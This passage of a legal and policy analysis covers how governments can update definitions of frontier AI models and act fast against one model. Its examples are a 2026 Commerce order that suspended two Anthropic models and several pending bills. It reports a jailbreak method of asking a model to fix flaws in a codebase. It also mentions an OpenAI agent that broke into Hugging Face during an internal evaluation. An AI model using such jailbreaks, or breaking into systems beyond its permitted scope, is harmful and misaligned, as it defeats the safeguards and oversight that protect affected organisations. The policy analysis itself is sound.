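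Challengers asked the Supreme Court for a stricter limit in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The case concerned a levy on telecommunications companies that funds services in places such as rural areas, schools and libraries. The statute describes these services as an "evolving level" that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must set periodically as technology advances. The challengers said this let the FCC redefine its own powers. Six of the nine justices disagreed, because the FCC could still subsidise only services that were essential, affordable and widely used. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that a definition fixed on a landline in every home would have become obsolete long ago.

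The decision is probably the best precedent for letting an agency update a definition of "frontier model", if Congress writes comparable criteria into the statute. That precedent may not last. Justice Neil Gorsuch, one of the three dissenters, has argued since 2019 that Congress must make all the relevant policy decisions and leave agencies only the details. The Yale Journal on Regulation suggests that the majority felt less need to tighten the doctrine because the Court had already limited agencies in other ways.

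One of those ways is the *major questions doctrine*, which requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress before it claims power over a matter of great economic or political significance. The Court first named the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it rejected a rule on carbon emissions from power plants. *Legal Considerations* imagines a licensing law for frontier models that lets Commerce set the "technical conditions" for coverage. In its example, Commerce uses a compute threshold for ten years, until developers invent a kind of system that reaches the frontier with little computation. Commerce then adds a capability test to cover it. A sceptical judge could hold that Congress had never clearly approved this wider control.

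Kestrel would be such a system. Its developer would have a stronger case against a licence than against a duty to file reports, because it is hard to argue that a reporting duty for a dozen or so companies is a major question.

In February 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that a 1977 emergency law, which lets the president "regulate" imports, does not let him impose tariffs. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough. It is therefore unsettled how far the doctrine applies in emergencies, but an administration would have reason to doubt that courts would find new AI powers in an old emergency statute.

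In June 2026, the Court also made it harder to protect expert regulators from politics by holding in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. In *What the Most Important Separate Opinion of the October 2025 Term Means*, the law firm Epstein Becker Green expects the reasoning to extend to other independent commissions, though the Court left the Federal Reserve out of its ruling. Congress could still create an expert commission for AI, but probably could not stop a president from replacing its members.

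Gorsuch warned in a separate opinion that Congress can give away a power more easily than it can take it back. It can grant the power by a simple majority, but a president who wants to keep it can veto a bill to revoke it, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Legislators who fear that a future president will misuse an AI power therefore have to write limits into the original law.

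### What the European Commission may change

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows legislators to delegate only the power to supplement or amend "non-essential elements" of a law. The treaty reserves the essential elements, those that involve political choices, for the legislature. The law must also define the aims, content, scope and duration of the delegated power.

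The Court of Justice enforced this limit in 2012, when it annulled a Council decision on patrols at the EU's sea borders. The Council had treated the decision as only a supplement to the existing border code, but it gave border guards powers such as stopping ships and sending passengers back. These powers required political choices and could interfere with fundamental rights.

The AI Act's compute threshold easily qualifies as a non-essential element. Legislators decided that the most capable models should carry extra duties and left the Commission to update the threshold. A delegated act that added a benchmark should also be lawful, since the Act provides for it. The Commission could not use a delegated act to ban Kestrel's training method or require a licence for every model, because the legislators never adopted such a policy. Its power to issue delegated acts runs for five years from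 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

EU law also limits what expert bodies may decide. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice held that a European authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers to bodies under private law, subject to its supervision, but not wide discretion over policy. In 2014 the Court allowed the EU's securities regulator to ban short selling in emergencies, because the law set precise conditions and courts could review each ban.

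These cases probably help explain why the AI Act's scientific panel can send an alert about Kestrel but cannot designate it. Legislators might be able to let an expert agency designate models under a narrow list of conditions, but a general power to decide which AI risks are acceptable would almost certainly fail.

### Laws that adopt somebody else's standard

A law can borrow an existing edition of an outside body's standard with few legal problems, since legislators can read it before they vote. But the law then stays with that edition. For example, the legal definition of a small electric motor refers to the trade association's 1987 standard, which required a general-purpose motor to have an open casing. A later edition also allowed enclosed motors. The environmental group Earthjustice asked the Department of Energy to cover enclosed motors in its 2010 rule, but the department concluded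 that the 1987 text bound it.

An AI law could avoid this by referring to whatever edition is current. For example, it might cover any model with a time horizon above 24 hours on METR's latest tasks. When METR changed its tasks, the law's coverage would change the same day.

Courts object to laws that automatically adopt future versions of an outside standard, because legislators would be approving a text that does not exist yet, and its author could then change people's legal duties without being accountable to anyone. Federal agencies face the same limit, because the Office of the Federal Register lets their regulations incorporate only the edition it has approved. The objection is strongest if the standard's author has a stake in the result. In 1936, the Supreme Court struck down a law that let certain coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors, calling it "delegation in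 its most obnoxious form". A capability test written by the leading AI developers and binding on their smaller rivals would be open to the same objection.

Some automatic links are less troubling because the party they depend on isn't writing rules. In 1968, California's Supreme Court upheld a proposal to tie firefighters' pay in the city of Alhambra to pay in Los Angeles. Alhambra would have made the policy choice itself, and Los Angeles had its own reasons not to overpay. A legal definition that follows the best open-weight model is similar, as long as companies don't release models in order to change what the definition covers.

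#### An official's signature

Most of the objection no longer applies if an official has to approve the outside standard. In 1940, the Supreme Court upheld a new coal law that let boards of producers propose prices, which a government agency could approve, reject or change.

The Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to the telecommunications levy in 2025. A private company prepares the estimates behind the levy, and the FCC reviews them, revises them if necessary and publishes the resulting rate. The rate then counts as approved unless the FCC changes it within 14 days. The Court accepted this because the FCC kept the final decision throughout. An AI law could similarly let METR recommend a threshold, which an official would review and publish with a 14-day period for corrections.

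But the official needs real control, and courts disagree about how much. In 2020, Congress let a private authority write and help enforce safety rules for horse racing under FTC supervision. An amendment later allowed the FTC to reject the authority's rules. According to Courthouse News, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit upheld the arrangement because of the FTC's oversight.

The Fifth Circuit (2026) reached a different conclusion in June. Thornton (2026) reports in *For Second Time in Two Years, Fifth Circuit Rules HISA Enforcement Provisions Are Unconstitutional* that the court accepted the authority's role in writing rules but not its role in enforcing them. The authority can open investigations, impose fines and sue, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains. States led by Oklahoma have asked the Supreme Court to review the question.

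This matters for the private auditors in several AI laws and bills. An auditor that reports to a regulator is fairly safe from legal challenge, but a law that let the auditor fine Kestrel's developer, or block a release by withholding approval, would be at risk in the Fifth Circuit, which includes Texas.

#### A confirming vote

A confirming vote answers the objection more completely, because legislators adopt the new standard themselves. Congress would have to do this by passing an ordinary law. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down an arrangement that let one chamber alone cancel an executive decision. Congress therefore cannot copy the EU's procedure, in which either Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act.

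Congress can still reduce the harm from neglecting to update rules. To close military bases, it had an independent commission draw up a single list. The president had to accept or reject the whole list, and if he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a law against them within 45 days, which it never did. A yearly list of AI thresholds could follow the same procedure, with the president's approval serving as the required signature.

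### Writing a power that survives in court

Legislators face a tension when they draft an updating power. If they make it narrow, such as a power to change a FLOP number, officials may be unable to respond to a model like Kestrel. If they make it very broad, they invite a nondelegation challenge and give officials control over companies that nobody had in mind. One solution is to leave the measure open but define the purpose tightly. An invented clause might read:

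> The Under Secretary shall define "frontier model" and review the definition every year. The definition may use training compute, tested capabilities or any more accurate measure. It shall cover only models that are among the most advanced in some field, or that substantially increase the risk of mass casualties or major cyberattacks.

Because the clause names both the official and the term, a court would have little reason to conclude that Congress left the definition to judges. The express mention of capabilities would help the Under Secretary if a developer argued that Congress had approved only a compute threshold. The limits on coverage supply an intelligible principle. They also follow the Institute for Law & AI's recommendation of a purpose clause, so that officials cannot apply a law about extreme risks to ordinary chatbots.

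In its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025), the institute also recommended predictable reviews, a set procedure, a competent body with enough resources to make the updates, and limits on the options available. Congress could set a 30-day comment period and a deadline for the final rule, and waive White House review. With those changes, a rule covering Kestrel might take three or four months instead of 11. Keeping the old definition in force if a court struck down a new one would also help, because a lawsuit over Kestrel would then not free every other developer from the rules.

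### The case for keeping the limits

Evaluators can find out whether Kestrel can rob a small firm. They have no special authority on the political questions of how much of that risk a society should accept and how much it should make a developer spend to reduce it. Public comment also catches mistakes. An open comment period might have exposed the faulty industry forecast behind the 2002 increase in the supercomputer threshold.

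Gorsuch's opinion in *Slaughter* adds a reason to be wary of fast rule changes. Epstein Becker Green explains that when every agency answers to the president, a company that is out of favour could face action from several of them at once. If officials could also rewrite a definition overnight, they would have another way to punish the company.

Kagan answered in *Loper Bright* that agencies, unlike judges, at least report to a president whom voters can hold responsible. Delay also has consequences that nobody voted for. If a lawsuit holds up a rule for two years, Kestrel's developer goes without safeguards for that time, whatever Congress wanted.

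These doctrines may cause only part of the delay. Congress called for the motor standards in 1992. The Department of Energy took its first formal step in 2006 and issued the rule in 2010, and manufacturers had to comply from March 2015. The trade association sued only after the rule was final, 18 years after Congress had called for the standards. The European Commission has had clear authority to change its compute threshold since 2024, and no court has stopped it from doing so.

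## How quickly can a government act on findings about a single model?

Officials can act much faster against one model than change a general rule. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released two new models, the US Commerce Department issued an order that led the company to shut both off worldwide. The department issued the order without publishing an assessment, and withdrew the order less than three weeks later.

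### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has safeguards against misuse for tasks such as hacking, some of which Mythos 5 lacks. Anyone could use Fable 5, but according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), only selected partners could use Mythos 5.

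At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a government licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026).

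Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

Objections came quickly. In an open letter dated 14 June, more than 120 cybersecurity and other technology professionals asked the government to lift the order and commit to a new process for assessing AI risk, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Four days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask what tests the department had relied on, whether other public models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, and what it would take to lift the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

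On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day, CNA reports.

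The version with fewer safeguards came back first. Its users were the organisations on the list, which operate and defend critical infrastructure, and the government knew who they were. Fable 5, by contrast, was for the general public, so its safety depended much more on safeguards that the department thought people could get around.

### What the government had found

The concern was a *jailbreak*, a way of getting a model to do things its safeguards are meant to prevent. Accounts of how serious it was differ widely. According to press reports summarised in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company warned senior officials that researchers had gained access to the model's unrestricted hacking abilities, including finding unknown vulnerabilities and writing working code to exploit them. The administration told Axios that Amazon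 had raised the concern and that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak technique consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In a demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic had checked that other public models could find them without a jailbreak, and named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as one with comparable ability.

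Before Fable 5's release, the US government, the UK's AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. None found a *universal jailbreak*, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic accepted that narrower jailbreaks probably exist for every model. It argued that if one of those were enough for a recall, the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by every frontier developer.

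Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that when a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. As far as public reports show, CAISI has not published an evaluation.

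Neither account is conclusive. Anthropic had a lot of revenue at stake, and its comparison with GPT-5.5 covers only the flaws in the demonstration, not what a skilled attacker might achieve with the same trick. Officials may have had classified evidence, but the department lifted the order without explaining what had changed, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic fixed a serious problem or the department overreacted to a small one.

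Nobody disputed that the underlying model was good at hacking. The new information was that ordinary users might be able to use those abilities through a jailbreak. A jailbreak doesn't change the model's abilities, so it doesn't trigger a capability threshold. An emergency power therefore has to cover failed safeguards as well as newly discovered abilities.

### The legal basis and its weak points

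Lutnick used an *is-informed letter*, a private notice from the Commerce Department telling a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Kessler told the committee that the letters, unlike licence applications, do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

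According to Mayer Brown, the letter relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export regulation lets the department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

It is doubtful that either power covers access to an AI model. A customer who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives answers, not the model itself. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department treated remote use of software as outside export controls if the user received no technology or source code. A bill in Congress would extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its supporters think current law does not cover it. The military intelligence regulation also applies only to particular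 countries, but Lutnick's order covered every foreigner. The four House members asked whether the department had skipped the interagency review and public notice that the 2018 act requires before officials classify something as an emerging technology.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. The 2018 act exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary law on court review of agencies, so a challenger can't simply argue that the evidence was poor. The court may also have nothing left to decide, because the controls have ended.

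Even a doubtful power can change what companies do. Kessler told the committee that developers now know that if they stay out of the voluntary scheme in President Trump's June executive order, his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". OpenAI had already limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but he disliked "the government picking the customers".

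The order came three days after the release, which was still very fast compared with the 18-month phase-in of Illinois's main duties. But nobody outside the government knows when it made the assessment. American officials had been testing Fable 5's safeguards for weeks before the release, so the delay between assessment and order could have been longer than three days, or only a few hours.

Some of that speed came from features a law could keep. One official made the decision, it applied to one company, and it took effect at once. Lutnick also gave no detailed reasons and set no end date, but these omissions saved very little time. An official can write the reasons in a day, and a hearing can follow while the order is in force.

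### The FRONTIER Act: act first, hold the hearing later

The FRONTIER Act would put this sequence into law. Hashim and colleagues report that Representative Trahan's revised version would still let the government block dangerous models. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives details the procedure.

Suppose Heron has had its extra reinforcement learning, which takes it above 10^26 operations, and the Secretary of Commerce learns of a jailbreak that lets anyone use it against hospitals. Under the July text:

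1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that Heron presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" and issues a provisional order. No technical assessment is necessary at this stage. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request. The developer can see all the information behind the order, and the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
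3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner. The Secretary can't issue another one against the same activity without materially different facts.
4. To keep Heron off the market for longer, the Secretary must make a full finding and issue a final order. This lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding. The Secretary must publish final orders, although with redactions.

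A developer that violates an order faces a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California's S.B. 53 does, and calls it *imminent* if it is "present or impending". Read literally, this means the risk must exist now, but the harm could be years away. The Secretary could argue that a model already presents an imminent risk if it might help someone build a weapon in 2030. A judge could read the word more narrowly and, after *Loper Bright*, would not have to defer to the Secretary's reading.

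Anthropic's argument about GPT-5.5 would also be hard to judge under this bill, because it is unclear whether a model's dangerous capabilities are excused if another model has them too. A model's help with a cyber weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", which seems to favour a developer whose rivals offer the same help. But a separate exception for public information does not cover information that is available only from other foundation models.

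A larger gap is that, except for constitutional claims, no court can review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. The June 2026 controls lasted 18 days, so they would have fit within the 45 days. A Secretary could shut down a model for six weeks and let the order lapse without ever having to defend the evidence before a judge. The hearing offers some protection, but the Secretary may choose the officer who runs it. Congress could close the gap by letting a court review the order after, say, two weeks.

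Once an order is final, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it. The judge considers only whether the decision was lawful and reasonable.

The bill is also meant to prevent another June letter. Its procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue over any other attempt. However, Lutnick cited the danger that the models would reach foreign military intelligence services. A future official could give the same reason and argue that the restriction is not based on catastrophic risk.

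An emergency order could not cover Kestrel because its training used too little computation. But an order against Heron would normally extend to any model that a developer later trained largely on Heron's outputs, so it could cover a small copy like Wren. This reach is unusually broad for a bill with a compute threshold.

### The MONITOR Act: approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a pending bill, would require Heron's developer to get approval before releasing the model, so the government would not need to find that it was dangerous. Independent organisations would test the model under a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalising what the Trump administration already does. They do not mention a deadline for the decision or an appeal.

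The testing deadline may matter as much as the testing standard. Under a blueprint OpenAI published in June 2026, CAISI would have to test each frontier model but could not block its release, which would go ahead if the deadline passed. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that such a requirement has force only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. If releases instead had to wait for the regulator to finish, a staff shortage would delay every developer, including those with harmless models. The institute also suggests that with only about five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private auditing industry from nothing.

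For open-weight models, approval before release has a clear advantage over an emergency order, because the government may not be able to act at all once the weights are public. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because the model ran on computers under its control. If Heron's developer publishes the weights, an order three days later will not bring back the copies.

Schiff argues that companies can't be left to police themselves because of "too much profit motive" and a collective action problem, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. A company that delays a release for safety reasons can lose customers to one that doesn't. An approval rule makes both companies wait, but the less careful one may still win approval first if the tests are poor.

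A rule that applies only at release can fail to cover dangers that arise inside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models, including one it had not released, had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, however, because it covers only systems that companies offer to others and only incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

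### The SAFE AI Act: evaluators inside the company

The SAFE AI Act deals with internal use directly. Its sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, whether for customers or for their own staff. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. (The draft would also allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.)

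The Secretary would have a separate emergency power to halt models. Rep. Sara Jacobs describes this as "targeted" authority for cases of "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The announcement promises strong government oversight with due process but does not explain how a developer would appeal.

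In June, evaluators already working at Anthropic could have tried the reported jailbreak on the day it arrived, compared the results with their earlier tests, and told Lutnick whether it unlocked anything new. The government would not have had to choose between another company's warning and the developer's word.

The draft's timing undermines this. Hashim and colleagues report that the power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, while most other measures would wait 18 months. If the evaluators and standards are among those measures, the Secretary could stop a model during that time but would have little new help in judging when to do so. This arrangement would resemble the June order with a firmer legal basis. Congress could send a small team of evaluators into the largest companies immediately and leave the full standards for later.

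### Anthropic's draft: the judge comes first

Anthropic's draft bill would require the government to go to court before restricting a model. Officials would have to show an imminent risk that the model would kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*.

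Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, whose comments thezvi reproduces, calls this bar absurdly high. By his account, the head of the agency would have to explain in detail why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the court would not defer to that judgement. The court would also have to consider how a restriction would harm the developer, but would not be instructed to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. Calvin also objects that the draft appears to stop states from suspending dangerous models themselves. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the law would make it even harder for a court to restrict an AI that threatens everyone.

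Going to court can be quick, since American judges can issue temporary orders within a day when somebody faces immediate harm. Proving that nothing else would work would be harder, because officials might need weeks to examine the alternatives. Under this draft, the evidence that Anthropic describes would almost certainly not have been enough for the government to stop Fable 5. Even if the more alarming press reports were right, the government might have failed, because the developer could have offered to patch the jailbreak.

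Anthropic understandably wants a judge involved, because it lost its two newest models because of a letter that gave no detailed reasons. In its June statement, it said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A spokesperson called the draft's policies sensible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, seemed to go further on 30 November, when he proposed independent safety tests and government authority to block models that officials consider unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

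| Power | Status | Finding needed | Who decides | Speed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 letter | Used, then withdrawn | Unacceptable risk that the models reach foreign military intelligence | Commerce Secretary | Three days after release | No set procedure; a customer sued |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Pending bill, under revision | Imminent catastrophic risk: a preliminary determination for 45 days, a full finding for 90 | Commerce Secretary | At once in urgent cases | Hearing decision within 30 days of a request; court after a final order |
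| MONITOR Act | Pending bill | Approval of the model | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Before release | Hashim and colleagues mention none |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Serious and immediate danger for a halt; unacceptable danger for a block on release | Commerce Secretary | Halting power almost at once; most other measures after 18 months | Sponsors promise due process |
| Anthropic's draft | Private draft, under revision | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, with no alternative | A court | Depends on the court and on the time needed to prepare the case | The developer's interests count before any order |

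### How much proof an emergency needs

A fast assessment makes more mistakes, and most of them will be false alarms if dangerous models are rare. Suppose companies release 100 frontier models, two of which are dangerous enough to halt. A three-day test that catches 90% of dangerous models but also flags 10% of harmless ones would lead to about 12 orders, ten of them against harmless models. A four-week test that flags only 1% of harmless models would lead to about three orders, one of them a mistake, but the dangerous models would be on sale for those four weeks.

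Failing the three-day test is enough reason to halt a model if the chance that the model will otherwise cause harm, multiplied by the size of the harm, is greater than the cost of the halt. Suppose a four-week halt costs $500 million and every dangerous model would do its harm within that time. A model that fails the test has about a 16% chance of being dangerous, so the halt prevents about $1.6 billion of expected harm if the harm would be $10 billion, but only $160 million if it would be $1 billion. The halt is worth its cost only in the first case.

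A judge who required the danger to be more likely than not would refuse both orders. That standard is reasonable for a permanent ban but too strict for a short halt to prevent a very large harm. The FRONTIER Act's "adequate evidence" standard seems closer to right. American procurement rules use the same phrase, meaning enough information to support a reasonable belief, as the standard for suspending a contractor before an investigation is complete. The government could use the fast test to justify the first few weeks of a halt and the slower one to decide whether to continue it.

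This reasoning assumes that officials want to get the answer right. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply equally to all. Just Security notes that the Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, which led some people to suspect that the government was targeting the company. That suspicion is hard to prove or disprove unless the government publishes its reasons.

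When the government issues an emergency order against one model, a law could require it to run the same test on the nearest rival models within about two weeks. If GPT-5.5 had done everything that worried officials about Fable 5, the department would have had to restrict both, drop the order or explain why it treated them differently. This would help with both mistakes and favouritism, and House members have already asked Lutnick whether the department evaluated all models against the same standard. The requirement would not delay the first order, and developers could hardly object to a comparison that Anthropic relied on.

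The safety advocates have a stronger case on delay than on secrecy. A long court fight over a dangerous model could make the power useless, but publishing the reasons afterwards, with sensitive details removed, reduces safety very little. Secrecy is easiest to justify while a jailbreak still works, because a description could help attackers. It is much harder to justify once the developer has fixed the problem, and the department could then have published a summary of what it found in Fable 5.

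Even a well-founded order against one model leaves the same ability available in others. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish a temporary export control on every model with the technical features that concern it, once it has identified those features. Developers could then check their own models before release instead of waiting for a letter.

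## Can a rule limit the pace of progress instead of a fixed level?

Instead of writing rules faster, governments could slow AI development so that assessments can catch up. They could also adopt rules that add duties when models improve much faster than before. Proposals of both kinds appeared in 2026, but none is law.

Much of the concern is about *recursive self-improvement*, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses to mean an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. Anthropic says no system can do this yet, but AI is already speeding up its work. If each model shortens the time to the next, a rule that takes 18 months to arrive will be further behind each time. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a full day to say hello, and a limit on pace rests on the assumption that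 legislatures will stay slow.

### What has been proposed

The July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It does not ask for limits. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed it, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides.

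Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, responded with the pending Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. Under the bill, CAISI would track how well AI systems can develop later models on their own and test for this ability before release. It could also request companies' internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much of the work no human reviews. The bill would set no limit, so a developer whose figures suddenly doubled would have no new duties. But a limit on pace needs a baseline, and Whitesides's office says the government has no reliable way to track these abilities.

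Dario Amodei's essay of 30 November proposes requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next generation. The rule would apply to models with a large gain in capability, and an agency could extend the wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, with an exception for safety and security research. It has also delayed the main training of its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if its safety work isn't ready, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

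OpenAI's leaders published a different idea a few hours later. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes it as a flexible limit on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. That would limit the level of intelligence, which a regulator would need a way to measure.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would grant the broadest power. In the text Hashim and colleagues quote, CAISI could make companies specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. It could also require a set level of "meaningful human oversight", which in their view would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Because the draft names these powers, a court would have less reason to hold that Congress never approved them. Like most of the draft, though, these powers might not take effect for 18 months.

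A regulator could fairly easily check the draft's bound on inputs, such as a rule that a developer may at most double its training compute each year. But a company that adopted Kestrel's training method could make a large jump in capability without using any more compute. The draft's bound on capabilities would cover that jump, but only if the regulator had a reliable index of capability.

### What a waiting period would do

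A 90-day wait would usually delay the next model by less than 90 days, because the developer could keep working with its older models.

Suppose that researchers without AI would need 12 months to develop a new generation. They work twice as fast with Heron's predecessor and three times as fast with Heron. Without a wait, the developer uses Heron from the start and finishes in four months. With a 90-day wait, it does half the work with the predecessor in the first three months, then the other half with Heron in two. The total is five months, one month longer than without the wait.

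As long as the older model can't finish the job during the wait, the delay is:

delay = length of wait × (1 − speed with old model ÷ speed with new model)

| Speed with old model | Speed with new model | Time without a wait | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 times | 4 months | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 3 times | 12 times | 1 month | 11 days | 45 days | 68 days |

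A wait therefore slows research only a little when each model is slightly more useful than the last, and much more when a new model would greatly speed research up. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. In any 90-day period, only models that existed at the start could help with the research, so a company couldn't go through five generations in a month by having each one build the next.

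The wait would also give evaluators time for testing. METR could measure a time horizon well within 60 days, but an 11-week study like the one it did at Anthropic would need the longer wait of 90 days.

A legislature would still have to define what counts as a large gain in capability. If the law required a waiting period after a gain of ten points on some index, a developer could train three models in a row, each eight points better than the last, and never have to wait. Regulators could prevent this by measuring each model's gain from the last model that completed a waiting period.

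The exception for safety research is harder to police. An experiment that makes training more stable may make the next model safer and cheaper to build. A regulator would need records of which model worked on which project, and someone inside the company who could check that the records were accurate. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that the huge computing infrastructure behind frontier AI complicates monitoring or enforcing a slowdown. Amodei's plan relies partly on independent evaluators with employee-level access. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that companies have not fully delivered such access because they want to protect their intellectual property.

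### A threshold for the speed of progress

Anterola and colleagues propose a trigger based on speed, to cover AI that automates AI research. They couldn't estimate the expected harm, as they did for cyberattacks, because nothing like this has happened before. They started instead from what the three leading companies had already accepted in their safety frameworks:

- Anthropic's threshold is double the rate of progress expected without significant help from AI, if automation is a plausible cause. This means two years' progress in one year.
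- OpenAI's is a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.
- Google DeepMind's is progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" after a model has been used to speed up development.

The paper treats Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds as equivalent in one respect, since both represent one extra year of progress. A company that doubles its pace for a year makes two years of progress in one. A company that goes five times as fast for three months makes 15 months of progress in three. The paper uses the second version, progress at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months, as a minimum that all three companies should be able to accept.

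Applying such a rule takes three steps. The first is to measure progress. The paper uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The second is to fit a baseline trend to a fixed period, such as 2024. If the period moved forward every year, steady acceleration would raise the trend too, and models might never exceed it. The third is to compare a company's newest frontier model with one it released at least three months earlier.

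The paper applies this to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, using scores from the company's own version of the index.

| Comparison | Gain in points | Days | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: Claude 3 Opus (122) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (138) | 16 | 357 | 16.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (145) to Mythos Preview (161) | 16 | 134 | 43.6 |
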